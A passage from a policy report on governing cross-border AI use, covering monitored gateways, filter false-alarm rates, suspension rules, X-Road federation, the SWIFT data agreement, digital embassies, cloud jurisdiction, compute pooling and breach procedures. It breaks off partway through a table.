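2. They agree whose certificates to accept. A certificate is a digital identity document with which a computer proves what organisation it belongs to.
3. They set the filters. Brazil's gateway checks the doctor's request on the way out, and Portugal's checks it on the way in.
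4. Both sides keep a signed and time-stamped record of the request, so neither can later alter or deny it.
5. They set alarm levels, which range from holding one message to closing the link.
6. They name the people who may suspend the link, and for how long.
7. They appoint auditors from both countries to compare the two sets of records.

The order matters because the gateway must be able to tell a poisons centre from an unknown company before a filter can apply different limits to them, and auditors can examine only records that someone decided to keep.

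### Access on published terms

The stronger side could use the list of permitted exchanges to favour its own companies or punish a partner. Telecoms regulators faced a similar problem in the 1990s. A new telephone company's customers needed to call the old monopoly's customers, and the monopoly could refuse the connection or charge a ruinous price for it.

The Negotiating Group on Basic Telecommunications' *Reference Paper* (1996) requires governments to ensure that any "major supplier" connects rivals to its network at any technically feasible point, at cost-oriented rates, and on terms no worse than it gives its own services. A major supplier is a company that can shape the terms of the market because it controls essential facilities or holds a strong position. It must publish its interconnection agreements or a standard offer, and a rival can take a dispute to an independent domestic body.

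These rules bind the WTO members that wrote them into their services commitments. According to ITU figures from around the start of 1998, about 63 of the 69 governments in the WTO's telecoms agreement had done so, in whole or in part. In 2004 a WTO panel ruled under them that Mexico had failed to ensure cost-oriented rates for American companies that needed to connect to Mexico's dominant operator.

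Whoever controls a gateway should publish one set of terms for everyone. A country whose company runs a widely used AI model could publish the price, the security tests and the waiting time for connecting to it, and a ministry in Brazil would get the same terms as one in France. Drafters should not copy the Reference Paper's right to connect at any technically feasible point, because monitoring works only if traffic passes through a few known places. The Reference Paper covers only telecoms, so it does not require any company to open an AI model to foreign users.

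### Recognising a foreign sender

In 2001, Estonia launched X-Road, software that organisations use to query one another's databases, and Finland later adopted it. Every participating organisation places a "security server" between its system and the network. These servers exchange messages directly and encrypt, sign and time-stamp each one.

*Challenges of Federating National Data Access Infrastructures* (Freudenthal and Willemson) explains how the Estonian and Finnish systems recognise each other. Each country's authority publishes a signed file that lists its member organisations and the certificate issuers it trusts. The authorities swap the addresses of these files and the keys for checking them, and each adds the other's to its own configuration. An Estonian server can then verify a Finnish certificate without contacting the Finnish issuer. If Finland connected to a third country, Estonia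 would recognise that country's organisations only if it chose to.

The legal basis is *Trust Federation of Estonian X-tee and Finnish Palveluväylä* (2016), a nine-page binding agreement, rather than a treaty, between two agencies, the Estonian Information System Authority and the Finnish Population Register Centre. It covers only the transport of data and gives nobody a right to use the data. A tax office that wants foreign records must make a separate agreement with the office that holds them. Each agency runs its own system under its own national law and EU law.

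The connection opened in February 2018, according to the Population Register Centre of Finland (2018). OECD's *X-Road Trust Federation for Cross-border Data Exchange* reports that tax boards, business registers and population registers now use it. The population registers had previously exchanged data in batches, on average once a year, according to X-Road's *Estonia and Finland launch automated data exchange between population registers* (2024). According to The Baltic Course, one practical reason for the change was that Estonia's register used to miss changes of address within Finland by the almost 53,000 Estonian citizens who live there permanently.

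Estonia and Finland did not have matching standards, even though they are friendly neighbours and both in the EU. Freudenthal and Willemson, who worked at Cybernetica, the company that developed X-Road, described the differences before the link opened. At that time Estonia required costly certified devices for signing messages, while Finnish organisations could choose their own method. Estonian servers logged and archived messages for use as evidence, but Finland did not use the logging function. A Finnish office that acted on wrong Estonian data might have been unable to prove what it had received. These settings may have changed since.

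The two countries also differed in how long a stolen certificate could keep working after its issuer cancelled it. Once an issuer confirms that a certificate is valid, servers accept that confirmation for up to 8 hours in Estonia and 23.5 hours in Finland. If an issuer confirmed a stolen certificate at 8:59 and cancelled it at 9:00, the thief could use the old confirmation until 16:59 under the Estonian setting and until 8:29 the next morning under the Finnish one.

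Members of a larger group should therefore agree on minimum standards for certificates, cancellation and logs before they connect their systems. Otherwise, each member relies in practice on the weakest standard in the group. A common text would also save work, because ten countries connecting in pairs would need 45 agreements, and twenty would need 190.

X-Road checks the identity of organisations, not individuals, so a hospital is responsible for deciding which of its doctors may send requests. Checking only the organisation may be too coarse for AI agents. If each agent had its own short-lived certificate that named the hospital as responsible, the hospital could cancel a faulty agent's certificate and keep its other services running.

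### One million requests, ten of them harmful

Suppose a gateway passes a million requests a day to an AI model in Portugal. Ten are harmful, such as attempts to get instructions for making a nerve agent. Its filter catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless requests.

False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 a day

True alarms: 10 × 0.9 = 9 a day

Share of alarms that are true: 9 ÷ 1,009 ≈ 0.9%

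The filter wrongly flags only one harmless request in a thousand, but there are so many harmless requests that false alarms far outnumber correct ones. A reviewer would have to examine about 112 alarms to find one harmful request, and another harmful request would still get through every day.

If each alarm takes five minutes to review, reviewing them all takes 84 hours a day. At six hours of reviewing per shift, that requires 14 reviewers every day, or a staff of about 23 if each works 220 days a year. If the average review takes 20 minutes, perhaps because a chemist or translator has to read the text, the staff rises to about 93. Because only one alarm in 112 is a real case, reviewers may also start dismissing alarms out of habit.

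A second filter could be cheaper than more reviewers. If it cleared 95% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the true ones, about 59 alarms a day would remain, of which eight or nine would be true. Reviewing them would take about five hours, although keeping one person on duty day and night would still require a staff of about five. But about one and a half harmful requests would get through each day, up from one. These figures hold only if the two filters make different mistakes. If they were trained on the same examples, they would often make the same ones.

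These numbers rule out the simplest automatic cut-off, closing the link after every alarm, because the link would close every 86 seconds on average. Suspending the sender after each alarm would be nearly as bad. If 1,000 organisations sent 1,000 requests each, false alarms alone would suspend about 630 of them on an ordinary day. Holding only the flagged message is much more tolerable, because it delays one harmless request in a thousand.

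Repeated alarms from one sender are better evidence. An organisation that sends 1,000 harmless requests a day should set off about one false alarm a day. Automatic suspension at ten alarms in a day would rarely affect a harmless sender if errors fell at random, since one of the 1,000 organisations would reach ten by chance only about once in 25 years. But errors do not fall at random, and a poisons centre would reach ten in a morning, so it would need its own limit. An attacker could also stay below every limit by using ten organisations to send one harmful request each, so human reviewers would still have to look at single alarms.

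### Who may close the link

A workable set of alarm levels might look like this, with the numbers adjusted after a trial period.

| Trigger | Immediate response | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|
| One flagged message | The gateway holds the message | A reviewer on the receiving side, within an hour |
| Ten flagged messages from one sender in a day | The gateway suspends the sender | The two national operators, within a day |
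| A stolen key, or similar alarms from many senders | A duty officer suspends one type of link, starting with agents | Senior officials on both sides |
| An attack on the gateway itself | A duty officer closes the link | Ministers, within three days |

Existing agreements are less useful for emergencies. The Estonian and Finnish agencies must give six months' notice to end their arrangement, and can leave at once only if it is "indisputable" that the other side has misused the link, or that no reasonable basis for cooperation remains and six months would be too long to wait. A duty officer could hardly establish either at three in the morning. The EU–US bank-data agreement lets either side suspend it immediately for a breach but expects them to consult first. An AI gateway needs a power that an officer can use within minutes, and it needs limits that stop a government from turning that power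 into a means of pressure:

> A party's duty officer may suspend a sender, a type of service or the whole link for up to 72 hours to stop a suspected attack or serious misuse. The officer shall inform the other party within one hour and supply evidence within 24 hours. The suspension shall end after 72 hours unless a minister extends it in writing, with reasons. Requests on the agreed emergency list shall continue to cross the link unless they are the source of the danger.

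The automatic reopening matters most because a government that wants to keep the link closed must say so publicly and accept review under the agreement's dispute procedure.

Some governments want the right to leave an agreement even if no one has breached it. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed that the EU should be able to end police data-sharing with trusted non-EU countries after a "radical change of regime" in one of them, according to Euronews' *The Hague wants EU police data deals to end after ‘regime change’* (2026). The worry is reasonable, since a new government inherits its predecessor's access. But the phrase is vague enough to cover an ordinary election whose result a partner dislikes. A gateway agreement could use narrower triggers, such as the abolition of the partner's data protection authority or a refusal to admit auditors.

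NATO plans for disconnection before it connects national military networks. Under Federated Mission Networking, its members and partners join their networks for a particular operation or exercise and dissolve the joint network afterwards. NATO's *Federated Mission Networking* traces this approach to lessons from the network that allies used in Afghanistan. The framework consists of standards and procedures under NATO's Military Committee and is not a treaty. According to an encyclopedia entry also titled *Federated Mission Networking*, the framework has 40 members, including seven countries outside the alliance, and its products include written instructions for joining, membership and exit.

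Countries keep command of their own equipment and jointly test whether their systems work together, as NATO (2023) describes. They can take part at different levels. One country may bring a network with all the essential services, another only some of them, and a third may join as a "hosted user" on someone else's network. This range of options would suit a gateway group with small members that cannot afford round-the-clock reviewers.

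Participants should therefore write and rehearse the exit procedure before their systems exchange any messages. They should also test their national systems, which may not meet the agreed standards. NATO (2025) lists failure to comply with the shared specifications as a shortfall that reduces its ability to command forces in exercises and operations. This model has limits for an AI agreement because its participants are allies or close partners who already expect to fight on the same side.

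### Auditing the other side

The bank-data agreement is a better guide where trust is weaker. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began ordering SWIFT, the company that carries payment messages between banks, to hand over records stored in the United States. In January 2010, SWIFT created a separate European storage zone, so the Treasury needed European cooperation to continue the programme. The European Parliament refused its consent to the first deal. A revised, binding treaty, the *Agreement on the processing and transfer of financial messaging data* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2010), took effect that August.

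The Treasury must send a copy of each request for data to Europol, the EU's police agency, which checks that the request is as narrow as possible. SWIFT then sends the data and logs the transfer. A Treasury analyst may search the data for a person only with prior evidence that links that person to terrorism or its financing, and must record that evidence. Independent overseers can examine any search as it happens, demand more justification and block it.

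The European Commission chooses only one of the four overseers, and the United States must agree to its candidate and grant a security clearance. SWIFT appoints the other three. In the three years to November 2021, according to the Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022), the overseers checked each of the 29,807 searches within one working day. They queried 697 and blocked 114, or about 0.4%, because the search terms were too broad. The Treasury did not pass on any results until the overseers had finished.

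The lesson is that the other side's reviewer should work where the searches happen and be able to stop a search before its results leave the room. Overseers could check every search because the analysts made only about 40 per working day, roughly ten for each overseer. Foreign overseers could not check every request at a gateway that handles a million a day. They would do better to examine alarms, random samples and every change to the filter's rules.

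For the 2022 review, the EU team examined 20 randomly chosen searches in detail and found no violations. On its own, a clean sample of 20 would be weak evidence, because it would still occur 5% of the time if 14% of all searches broke the rules. Lowering that 14% to 1% would take about 300 clean results. A sample of 20 was enough for the bank-data reviewers because the overseers had already checked every search, but auditors of a busy gateway would need a larger one.

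Auditors could select several hundred message numbers each month and ask both countries for their records. A mismatch would reveal a missing or altered record. They could compare hashes, the short codes proposed for checking data centres, and open the full text only when the hashes differ. The members would also have to decide who may see traffic statistics. In X-Road, an organisation sees monitoring data about its own traffic, while the national operator sees data about all traffic, according to Interoperable Europe's *X-Road*. A foreign auditor with the operator's access could learn which ministries were busy during a crisis.

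Overseers can lose their independence after an agreement begins. The Record's *European lawmaker says EU is committed to continuing data transfers to US* (2025) reports that the Trump administration ordered all the Democratic members of the US privacy oversight board to resign, which raised fears for a separate transatlantic data agreement. An overseer appointed by the other party is harder for a government to remove. Under its preamble, the bank-data agreement sets no precedent for later arrangements, but negotiators can still copy its design.

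### Two proposals for AI

*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a July paper from the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, models its proposal for AI governance on bank regulation. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed on common standards for banks whose failure could endanger the global system and left most other banking rules to each country. The paper proposes a similar division for AI, with a small set of binding rules, a larger area of voluntary technical cooperation, and national discretion over the rest.

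*Algorithmic Sovereignty and Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay posted to the internet forum LessWrong, proposes that each bloc of states should control its own critical AI systems and connect them to those of other blocs through a neutral bridge. The essay has little standing because the forum automatically rejected it under a rule against work that relies on language models, but it addresses the connection between rival systems more directly than Stauffacher does. Neither the essay's proposal nor Stauffacher's has legal force.

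| Proposal | What it specifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stauffacher | Binding rules on loss of control and on biological, cyber and military misuse, for models above 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ training operations with demonstrated new capabilities; voluntary common formats for tests and incident reports; national control of content and data rules | How national systems would connect, who would inspect them, and what would follow a breach |
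| Neutral-bridge essay | Open code that every bloc can audit; no bloc with a controlling majority; changes only by consensus among blocs; automatic disconnection of any state that uses the bridge for coercion | Who would run the machines, what may cross, how to identify senders, and what proof of coercion would suffice |

Stauffacher's layers could help organise a gateway. The binding rules would list the few kinds of traffic that every member must block, logs would share the format of the common incident reports, and each country would choose its other filters. The training threshold is less helpful, because the questions and answers that pass through a gateway do not reveal how much compute was used to train the model, so members would need a register of the models that the binding rules cover.

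Stauffacher also argues that most countries will reject binding rules unless they get access to AI in return, through open models, shared regional compute and development funding. A gateway could be one way to provide that access. A country without a large data centre could use a model in another member state, and its government would know which rules applied to each query.

The bridge essay is most persuasive on control of the system. Auditable code and a ban on controlling majorities would make it harder for one bloc to change the rules quietly, and each bloc could disconnect without bringing down its own services. The essay is weakest on automatic punishment. It concedes that a third party could fake an attack to make two rivals lose their connections, and that checking the evidence first would reintroduce human judgement. In the earlier example, more than 99% of alarms were false, so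 a system that punished states based on alarms would mostly punish innocent ones.

Its rules also conflict in a way the essay does not discuss. A bloc may disconnect whenever it chooses, but a bloc that disconnects to coerce another must lose its connection. Software can record that a link has closed but not why, and cutting off a bloc that has already left does not punish it. Disconnection would also harm some blocs more than others, since a bloc with its own leading models could manage without the bridge much longer than one that rents them.

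### Encryption, censorship and attack

Encryption would defeat a filter in the middle of the link. If the hospital in Fortaleza and the model in Lisbon encrypt their exchange, an observer between them can see who communicated, when and how much, but not the content of their messages. If they had to hand over their keys, anyone who stole the keys could read every message.

It is better to filter messages at both ends of the connection. X-Road's security servers sit beside each organisation's own system, where the text is still readable, and encrypt it only for transit. An AI gateway could similarly have one filter at the hospital, before encryption, and another at the model's data centre, after decryption. The model's operator would refuse requests that arrived by any other route. Private citizens' encrypted messages would be unaffected, since they do not need to pass through the gateway.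 The filters would not stop two corrupt organisations from hiding a message inside an innocent-looking file, but probably no method would do so reliably.

The objection about censorship is more serious. A filter that stops instructions for a nerve agent can also stop questions about a massacre or an opposition leader, and the police could use the logs to see who had asked. Governments that already censor would welcome an international agreement that appeared to endorse the equipment. Stauffacher's plan offers little protection against this because it leaves rules on content to each state.

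Drafters can make such abuse harder by confining the gateway to named public services and keeping ordinary internet traffic out of it. They can publish a short list of forbidden content, require every member's consent to add to it, and report how many messages were stopped under each category. They can also give people a way to complain. Under the bank-data agreement, a person can ask, through a national data protection authority, whether the Treasury has respected their rights, and can seek the correction of wrong data. These protections depend on courts and regulators that can defy their own government. If a member has no such courts or regulators, the others should limit the link to fixed-format data, which leaves a censor much less to read or suppress.

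Spying is a risk even between democracies. Europol's supervisory body, quoted in Statewatch's *EU-USA*, called the bank-data programme "a massive, regular, data transfer" and saw a tension with the duty to keep requests narrow. Overseers check the searches, but the United States already has the data by then. Similar arguments have begun over a planned EU–US agreement on border data. In August, Statewatch's *Latest EU-US data exchange draft shows EU still submitting to US demands* (2026) reported that the second revised draft had no major changes, despite what it called serious conflicts with EU law.

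A gateway can avoid much of this problem by sending answers instead of databases. If an Estonian office asks Finland for one person's address, it receives only that address, and the register stays in Helsinki. Members should also delete logs after a fixed period, just as the bank-data agreement requires the deletion of records that no search has used within five years. Investigators would lose some ability to look for patterns across a whole population, but many people would consider that an advantage.

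Finally, a gateway is an attractive target because an intruder could find keys, logs and traffic in one place. X-Road reduces this risk by having organisations exchange messages directly, so no central machine holds them all. It still relies on central servers to distribute the signed lists of trusted organisations. According to Freudenthal and Willemson, those lists stayed valid for 6 hours in Estonia and 72 in Finland. Organisations could therefore keep verifying one another for that long if an attack took the central server down. But a longer period also gives an organisation removed from the list more time to keep using X-Road.

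The danger can also be physical. Stauffacher writes that strikes on data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring states that had no part in the conflict. Members should therefore run at least two gateways in different places and ensure that essential services can work without either. The hospital in Fortaleza would need a procedure for treating a tourist whose record it cannot get. The best way to test that procedure is to close the link for a day each year.

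## Hosting data and AI computing in another state

A gateway connects systems that remain in their own countries. A government can also keep a copy of its registers, or run an AI service, on machines in another country. In a digital embassy, the two states agree on legal protection for those machines.

The oldest reason for a state to host data abroad is to keep functioning if it loses its servers at home. Estonia suffered large cyberattacks in 2007 and runs most public services online, so losing its servers could leave it without a land register or a list of citizens. The newer reasons are shortages of chips and electricity. A country that cannot buy enough advanced chips may be able to rent them in a host country that already has them.

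Access to power is a stronger reason to host computing abroad than its price. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, running at 10 megawatts all year, uses 87,600 megawatt-hours. If electricity costs $40 per megawatt-hour abroad and $100 at home, hosting abroad saves about $5.3 million a year, but that many H100s cost roughly $310 million in 2025. Li and Mueller, in *Shared infrastructure can enable sovereign AI*, cite reported waits of eight to ten years for a grid connection in Britain, longer than most chips stay useful.

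Moving data abroad can also replace one risk with another. In March 2026, drones hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Six months later, the company said it could not restart several of them, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that some customers lost data permanently. A second copy in another region would have saved those files, but legal immunity would not have.

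### The Estonia–Luxembourg agreement, clause by clause

Estonia and Luxembourg signed the first digital embassy agreement, a binding treaty of ten articles, on 20 June 2017. The Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017), the bill that put the treaty before Luxembourg's parliament, reproduces the full text.

| Article | Rule | Effect or limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Luxembourg provides a working room, gives Estonia's representative access and charges rent | The two authorities settle the price separately |
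| 3 | No Luxembourg official may enter without Estonia's approval, and no court may order a search or seizure | The treaty presumes approval in a fire or similar emergency |
| 4 | Luxembourg protects the room against intrusion and damage | The standard is the protection Luxembourg gives itself |
| 5 | Estonia's equipment and software licences are immune from legal process | Creditors cannot seize the servers |
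| 6 | The data count as Estonian state archives, and Luxembourg may not censor or restrict communications | If communications fail, the room gets the same priority as diplomatic missions |
| 7 | The room may serve only the agreed purpose | Renting out computing power would probably need an amendment |
| 8 | Three arbitrators make a final decision on disputes | If a side delays, the president of the International Court of Justice can appoint them |
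| 10 | Either state may leave on 24 months' notice | Luxembourg may return data and equipment only to Estonia's representative |

Articles 1 and 9 cover definitions and amendments.

The room remains on Luxembourg's soil, and local law fills gaps in the treaty. Luxembourg's government told its parliament that the centre is not legally an embassy and that the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations does not apply to it. The agreement gives people no immunity either, so although police may not enter the room, they could still arrest an Estonian technician outside it. Siim Sikkut, then the Estonian government's chief information officer, went too far when he described the room to Euronews (2019) as "our territory, our jurisdiction".

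The two states wrote a new treaty because nobody knew whether a court would treat servers as a diplomatic mission. Laura Kask, an Estonian official quoted in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, said Estonia did not want to be the first to test this in court.

If the treaty has ended and Luxembourg cannot identify Estonia's authorised representative, the end of Article 10 requires it to guard the data like its own archives and release them only to a legal representative of Estonia. This matters to Estonia because the Soviet Union annexed it in 1940, and its diplomats kept working for decades in countries that refused to recognise the annexation. But the treaty does not explain how to choose between two people who both claim to represent Estonia, so Luxembourg would in practice have to decide which government to recognise.

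The arrangement was cheap, with a planned cost of about €1 million to set up and €236,000 a year for five years, according to StrategEast's *Estonia to open first data embassy in Luxembourg*. The total of about €2.18 million matches the €2.2 million estimate reported by eesti.ca (2018). For this, Estonia planned to back up ten strategic datasets, according to e-Estonia (2020), the government's publicity service.

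Estonia could store the same data with a commercial cloud company, whose contract might promise compensation for an outage, which the treaty does not. But the contract would bind only the company, which would have to comply if a judge in the host country ordered a search. Daniel Nieto of the research firm Gartner, interviewed in *Data embassies and sovereign dispersion* (Allan, 2026), notes that ordinary backups abroad stay subject to the host country's courts and warrants. The treaty binds the host state, and Estonia owns the equipment. Euronews reports that Estonia tried Microsoft's cloud in 2014 and found that it gave too little control.

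### The World Economic Forum's framework

Few states have followed Estonia, though Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021. Gartner forecasts that at least 15% of countries in volatile regions will have formal agreements of this kind by 2029 (Davison, 2026, *Boom in data embassies predicted as nations combat ‘digital bullseye’ risk*).

The most detailed guidance for them is World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026), which the Forum published in May with the consultancy Bain & Company. It is voluntary guidance and creates no legal duties. It asks governments to settle five things:

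- **Political commitment:** support that will outlast a change of government, and a partner worth trusting.
- **Legal basis:** immunities, access, disclosure of data and the settlement of disputes.
- **Data management:** which data may go abroad, who may see them, and a log of every request for access.
- **Technical safeguards:** separation from other users, encryption, and a tested way to move out.
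- **Operational rules:** emergency drills, independent audits and published results.

The framework also compares legal forms. A host country can sign a treaty or pass a law that lets foreign customers keep their own country's law for data stored in its territory, as Bahrain has done. Saudi Arabia's Global AI Hub Law, still a draft when the framework appeared, would create three kinds of hub, ranging from a private site wholly under the guest country's law to shared facilities that also serve other customers.

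The Forum notes that a host law is quicker to set up than a treaty. It is also quicker to remove, because the host's legislature can repeal it without the guest's consent. A guest that relies on a host law should get at least the 24 months' notice that Estonia has. Bain sells advice to governments and companies that build such sites, so it gains if more are built. The checklist is still sound, but on shortages it suggests only that governments "may" set time-limited protections against surges in the host's own demand.

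### From a backup to a running service

A backup depends little on its host's power and network. If Luxembourg's power failed for a week, Estonia would still have its data at home and would lose nothing unless disaster struck Estonia in the same week. An AI service that answers hospitals' questions, however, stops as soon as the power or the network fails.

The host could therefore shut down the site by cutting its power, without anyone entering the protected room, and the 2017 treaty hardly addresses this. Article 2 provides for a room in "full working condition", which is enough for a few racks of servers but vague for a site drawing 10 megawatts. In a cold winter, the host's grid operator might have to choose between supplying that site and supplying 10,000 homes.

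A running service also needs outside connections. Luxembourg's parliamentary committee considered an online attack on the Estonian centre unlikely because the centre would not be connected to the internet, according to the Chambre des Députés' *Rapport de la Commission des affaires étrangères et européennes* (2017). An AI service cannot have that protection, and neither can what Nieto describes as a true data embassy, a live "digital twin" that takes over public services when the originals fail. Both would need a monitored gateway that filters and logs traffic.

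If the chips come from a third state, its export licence may also limit where they go and who uses them. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) describes how the United Arab Emirates spent a long time seeking American approval to buy AI chips. Immunity like that in Article 5 stops the host from seizing the guest's chips, but it does not entitle the guest to take them home if the exporting state objects.

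Inviolable premises could also become a hiding place. If officials cannot enter a room with 10,000 chips, neither the host nor anyone else can check whether the guest is training a model there. A hosting clause for AI should cover both supply and inspection:

> The host shall supply the agreed power and network capacity. In a shortage, it shall not cut them by a larger proportion than it does for its own government's essential computing. The guest shall admit the group's inspectors to count the chips and install agreed monitoring equipment. Inspectors shall not read the guest's data.

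### When the cloud company answers to a third state

Estonia's arrangement with Luxembourg involves two governments and no foreign cloud company. Luxembourg hosts the servers in a data centre its government owns, and an Estonian authority handles security, according to OECD OPSI, the OECD's observatory of innovation in government. Few host countries could offer a large AI service on those terms, because American companies own most of the world's compute.

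The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires cloud companies under American jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control" when they receive a valid order, even if the servers are abroad. Suppose Brazil's health ministry runs an AI service in Portugal on an American company's machines, and Portugal has agreed by treaty that the premises are inviolable. If an American court orders the company to produce the ministry's records, its staff can copy the files from Seattle without anyone entering the building. Portugal would not have broken the treaty, and the United States is not a party to it.

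The company may then face conflicting legal demands. Under EU data protection law, a foreign court's order is not sufficient grounds for handing over personal data unless an international agreement supports it. The company therefore risks a European fine if it complies and being held in contempt by an American court if it refuses. It can ask the American court to withdraw the order, but the act's special procedure for such conflicts covers only countries that have an agreement with the United States, such as Britain and Australia. Brazil could also claim immunity as a foreign state, but an American court would decide that claim.

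Companies have not solved this. A guide that graded seven large cloud providers on how much control they leave to customers found that none had an answer to the CLOUD Act, according to Anthony (2026), in *Scientific simulation meets AI sovereignty and the CLOUD Act*. An agreement between the host and the guest cannot solve it either. The provider's home state has to join, which is the best argument for a plurilateral text here:

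> A party that wants data held by another party's government in protected premises shall ask that government for the data and shall not order a company under its own jurisdiction to hand it over.

The United States might accept this for official records, since it would want the same protection for its own. It would be much less likely to accept it for private customers in a shared hub, because a suspect could put evidence out of reach by storing it there.

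### What encryption can prevent

A guest can also protect its data by encrypting it and keeping the keys. A company that receives an American order can then hand over only encrypted files, and police in the host state who copy the disks get nothing more. This is strong protection for a backup, but keeping the only keys at home is a poor choice for a state that fears invasion, because the copy abroad is useless if the keys are lost with the capital. The guest could instead split a key into five parts, any three of which can rebuild it, and keep each part in a different embassy. It could then still rebuild the key after losing two parts, and a thief who stole two would learn nothing about the key.

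An ordinary AI model cannot process encrypted data, so the data must be decrypted inside the chip, and the key has to go abroad too. Confidential computing is a chip feature meant to hide the data from the machine's owner while the model runs. The guest's computer releases the key only after the chip proves that it is running the right program.

Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory while it is being processed, stops a curious administrator from reading the data and makes it harder for a cloud company to comply with an order to hand over data in use. It offers weaker protection against the host state, which controls the building and can therefore get physical access to the servers. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that equipment costing under $1,000, attached to a server's memory, could extract secret keys from fully updated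 Intel and AMD systems. The guest must also trust the chip's maker, usually an American company, whose certificates prove that the chip is genuine.

| Threat | Encrypted storage with the guest's own keys | Shielded processing |
|---|---|---|
| Police copy the disks | Protects the content | Adds little |
| A third state orders the company to produce data | Protects stored data | Helps with data in use |
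| An administrator reads questions as the model runs | No protection | Usually works |
| A state laboratory tampers with the machines | Protects stored data | Doubtful |
| The host cuts the power, or a missile hits | No protection | No protection |

### Pooling capacity in a group

The last row of the table gives the main reason to include more than two states. A group could agree on one set of immunities, keep each member's essential data in at least two host countries, and use common formats so that work can move between sites. *Cooperative Digital Sovereignty and Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Belli and Bhinder for the intergovernmental Digital Cooperation Organization, suggests that linked computing systems and regional clouds may be more realistic for dependent countries than building everything alone.

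European countries already share supercomputers. Half the computing time on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, belongs to EuroHPC, a body set up under EU law, and the participating countries divide the other half according to what they paid. Dividing time by payment works for research, which can wait, but it would work poorly in an emergency, when the country that paid least may need the most time.

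In a hypothetical example, four members pay for a pool of 10,000 H100-equivalents, spread over three countries so that no host has more than 4,000. The largest site fails, leaving 6,000. Before the failure, members had asked for 10,500, including 3,000 for essential services such as hospitals and payments. Under the proposed order of access, essential services get their 3,000 first, and the members divide the remaining 3,000 in proportion to their contributions.

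| Member | Contribution | Essential need | Share by contribution alone | Share with essential work first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 2,500 |
| B | 2,500 | 600 | 1,500 | 1,350 |
| C | 1,500 | 400 | 900 | 850 |
| D | 1,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 1,300 |
| Total | 10,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |

If members' shares depended only on their contributions, D would be 400 chips short of what its hospitals and banks need, while A would have three times its essential requirement. Putting essential work first leaves A with 500 fewer chips. Within each member's remaining share, training should stop before services that people are using, because engineers can save a training run and resume it later. If a second site failed, the remaining 3,000 chips would just cover everyone's essential work. If capacity fell below that level, all members should cut essential work by the same percentage.

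The obvious way to cheat is to label ordinary demand as essential. If A relabelled 2,000 units of its ordinary demand, its share would rise from 2,500 to 3,500 and everyone else's would fall. Members should therefore declare their essential needs a year ahead, let the others audit them, and pay a standing fee for every chip they reserve. D's fees would be high for its size, but it would get more protection than any other member.

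The hosts need a separate rule because they control the machines and can ignore the table. Software that assigns work across all three sites should apply the table's order automatically, and a host that overrides it should have to notify the other members within an hour. As with a gateway, the group should switch off one site for a day each year, without picking a day when demand is low.

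## Dealing with breaches, disputes and withdrawal

A host that overrides the agreed order for sharing compute may be cheating, or its software may have a fault. Members need a procedure for telling the difference before anyone imposes a penalty. Without one, general treaty law applies. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), the other parties can suspend a treaty against a state that seriously breaches it only if they all agree. However, a party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and that state.

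### From query to expulsion

If inspectors find only 23,000 chips at a data centre whose accounts show 23,800, the members could deal with the missing 800 as follows. The deadlines and majorities are suggestions, and the accused member has no vote.

| Step | Who decides | Standard of proof | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Any member or the secretariat | A specific reason for concern | 14 days to answer |
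| Fact-finding | Inspectors go unless three-quarters of the other members object | Reasonable suspicion | 45 days |
| Time to correct | A technical panel from uninvolved countries | More likely than not that the member broke a rule | 60 days |
| Suspension of benefits | Two-thirds of the other members, while an arbitrator sets the amount | Clear and convincing evidence | 30 days to decide |
| Expulsion | Three-quarters of the other members | No reasonable doubt that the government broke the rules deliberately | After a year of suspension |

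Expelling a member requires stronger evidence than sending a query because the group would lose a member, and its inspectors would lose access to that country, over a mistake that would otherwise have wasted only a letter. Most queries should end once the member answers. The operator may have sent the chips for repair and forgotten to update the register. If a company stole them and the government prosecutes it, the government has done its part. Missing chips would be much more serious if the government had moved them to a military base.

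The voting rule for inspections comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, under which a member can demand an inspection at short notice and only a three-quarters vote can stop it. No member used this power in the convention's first 25 years, probably because governments dislike making accusations that may prove wrong. If a secretariat sent routine queries, governments would not have to make such accusations themselves.

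WTO procedure shows why the accused should not have a vote. Brazil and the United States failed to settle a dispute over American duties in talks on 25 September 2026. When Brazil asked for a panel on 24 November, the United States objected, according to WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). A government can block a panel this way only once, but doing so delays the case. The WTO's treatment of penalties is a better model, because an independent arbitrator keeps a government from setting the size of its own retaliation. In a dispute over olives, members authorised the EU to suspend trade concessions to the United States in line with an arbitrator's decision, as SUFE Academic Newsletter's *WTO members grant EU authorization to impose countermeasures against US* reports.

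Evidence from spies or satellites is harder to handle, because the government that holds it may refuse to show it. The members could let the technical panel examine it in private, but they should not suspend a member that has not seen at least a summary of the evidence against it.

The steps leading to suspension take 149 days, but at the speeds assumed earlier, 800 H100s could reach the strictest proposed limit on a training run, 10²⁴ operations, in about 36 days. The secretariat should therefore be able to pause chip deliveries as soon as a query goes unanswered, much as a duty officer can suspend a gateway. Deliveries would resume automatically if inspectors found no breach.

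### When breaking the rules pays

Suppose a member can make $60 million by secretly reselling chips to a restricted buyer. If caught by the other members, it keeps the money but loses some benefits. Its average gain is $60 million minus the chance of detection times the value of the lost benefits.

| Chance of detection | $100 million penalty | $200 million penalty | $400 million penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
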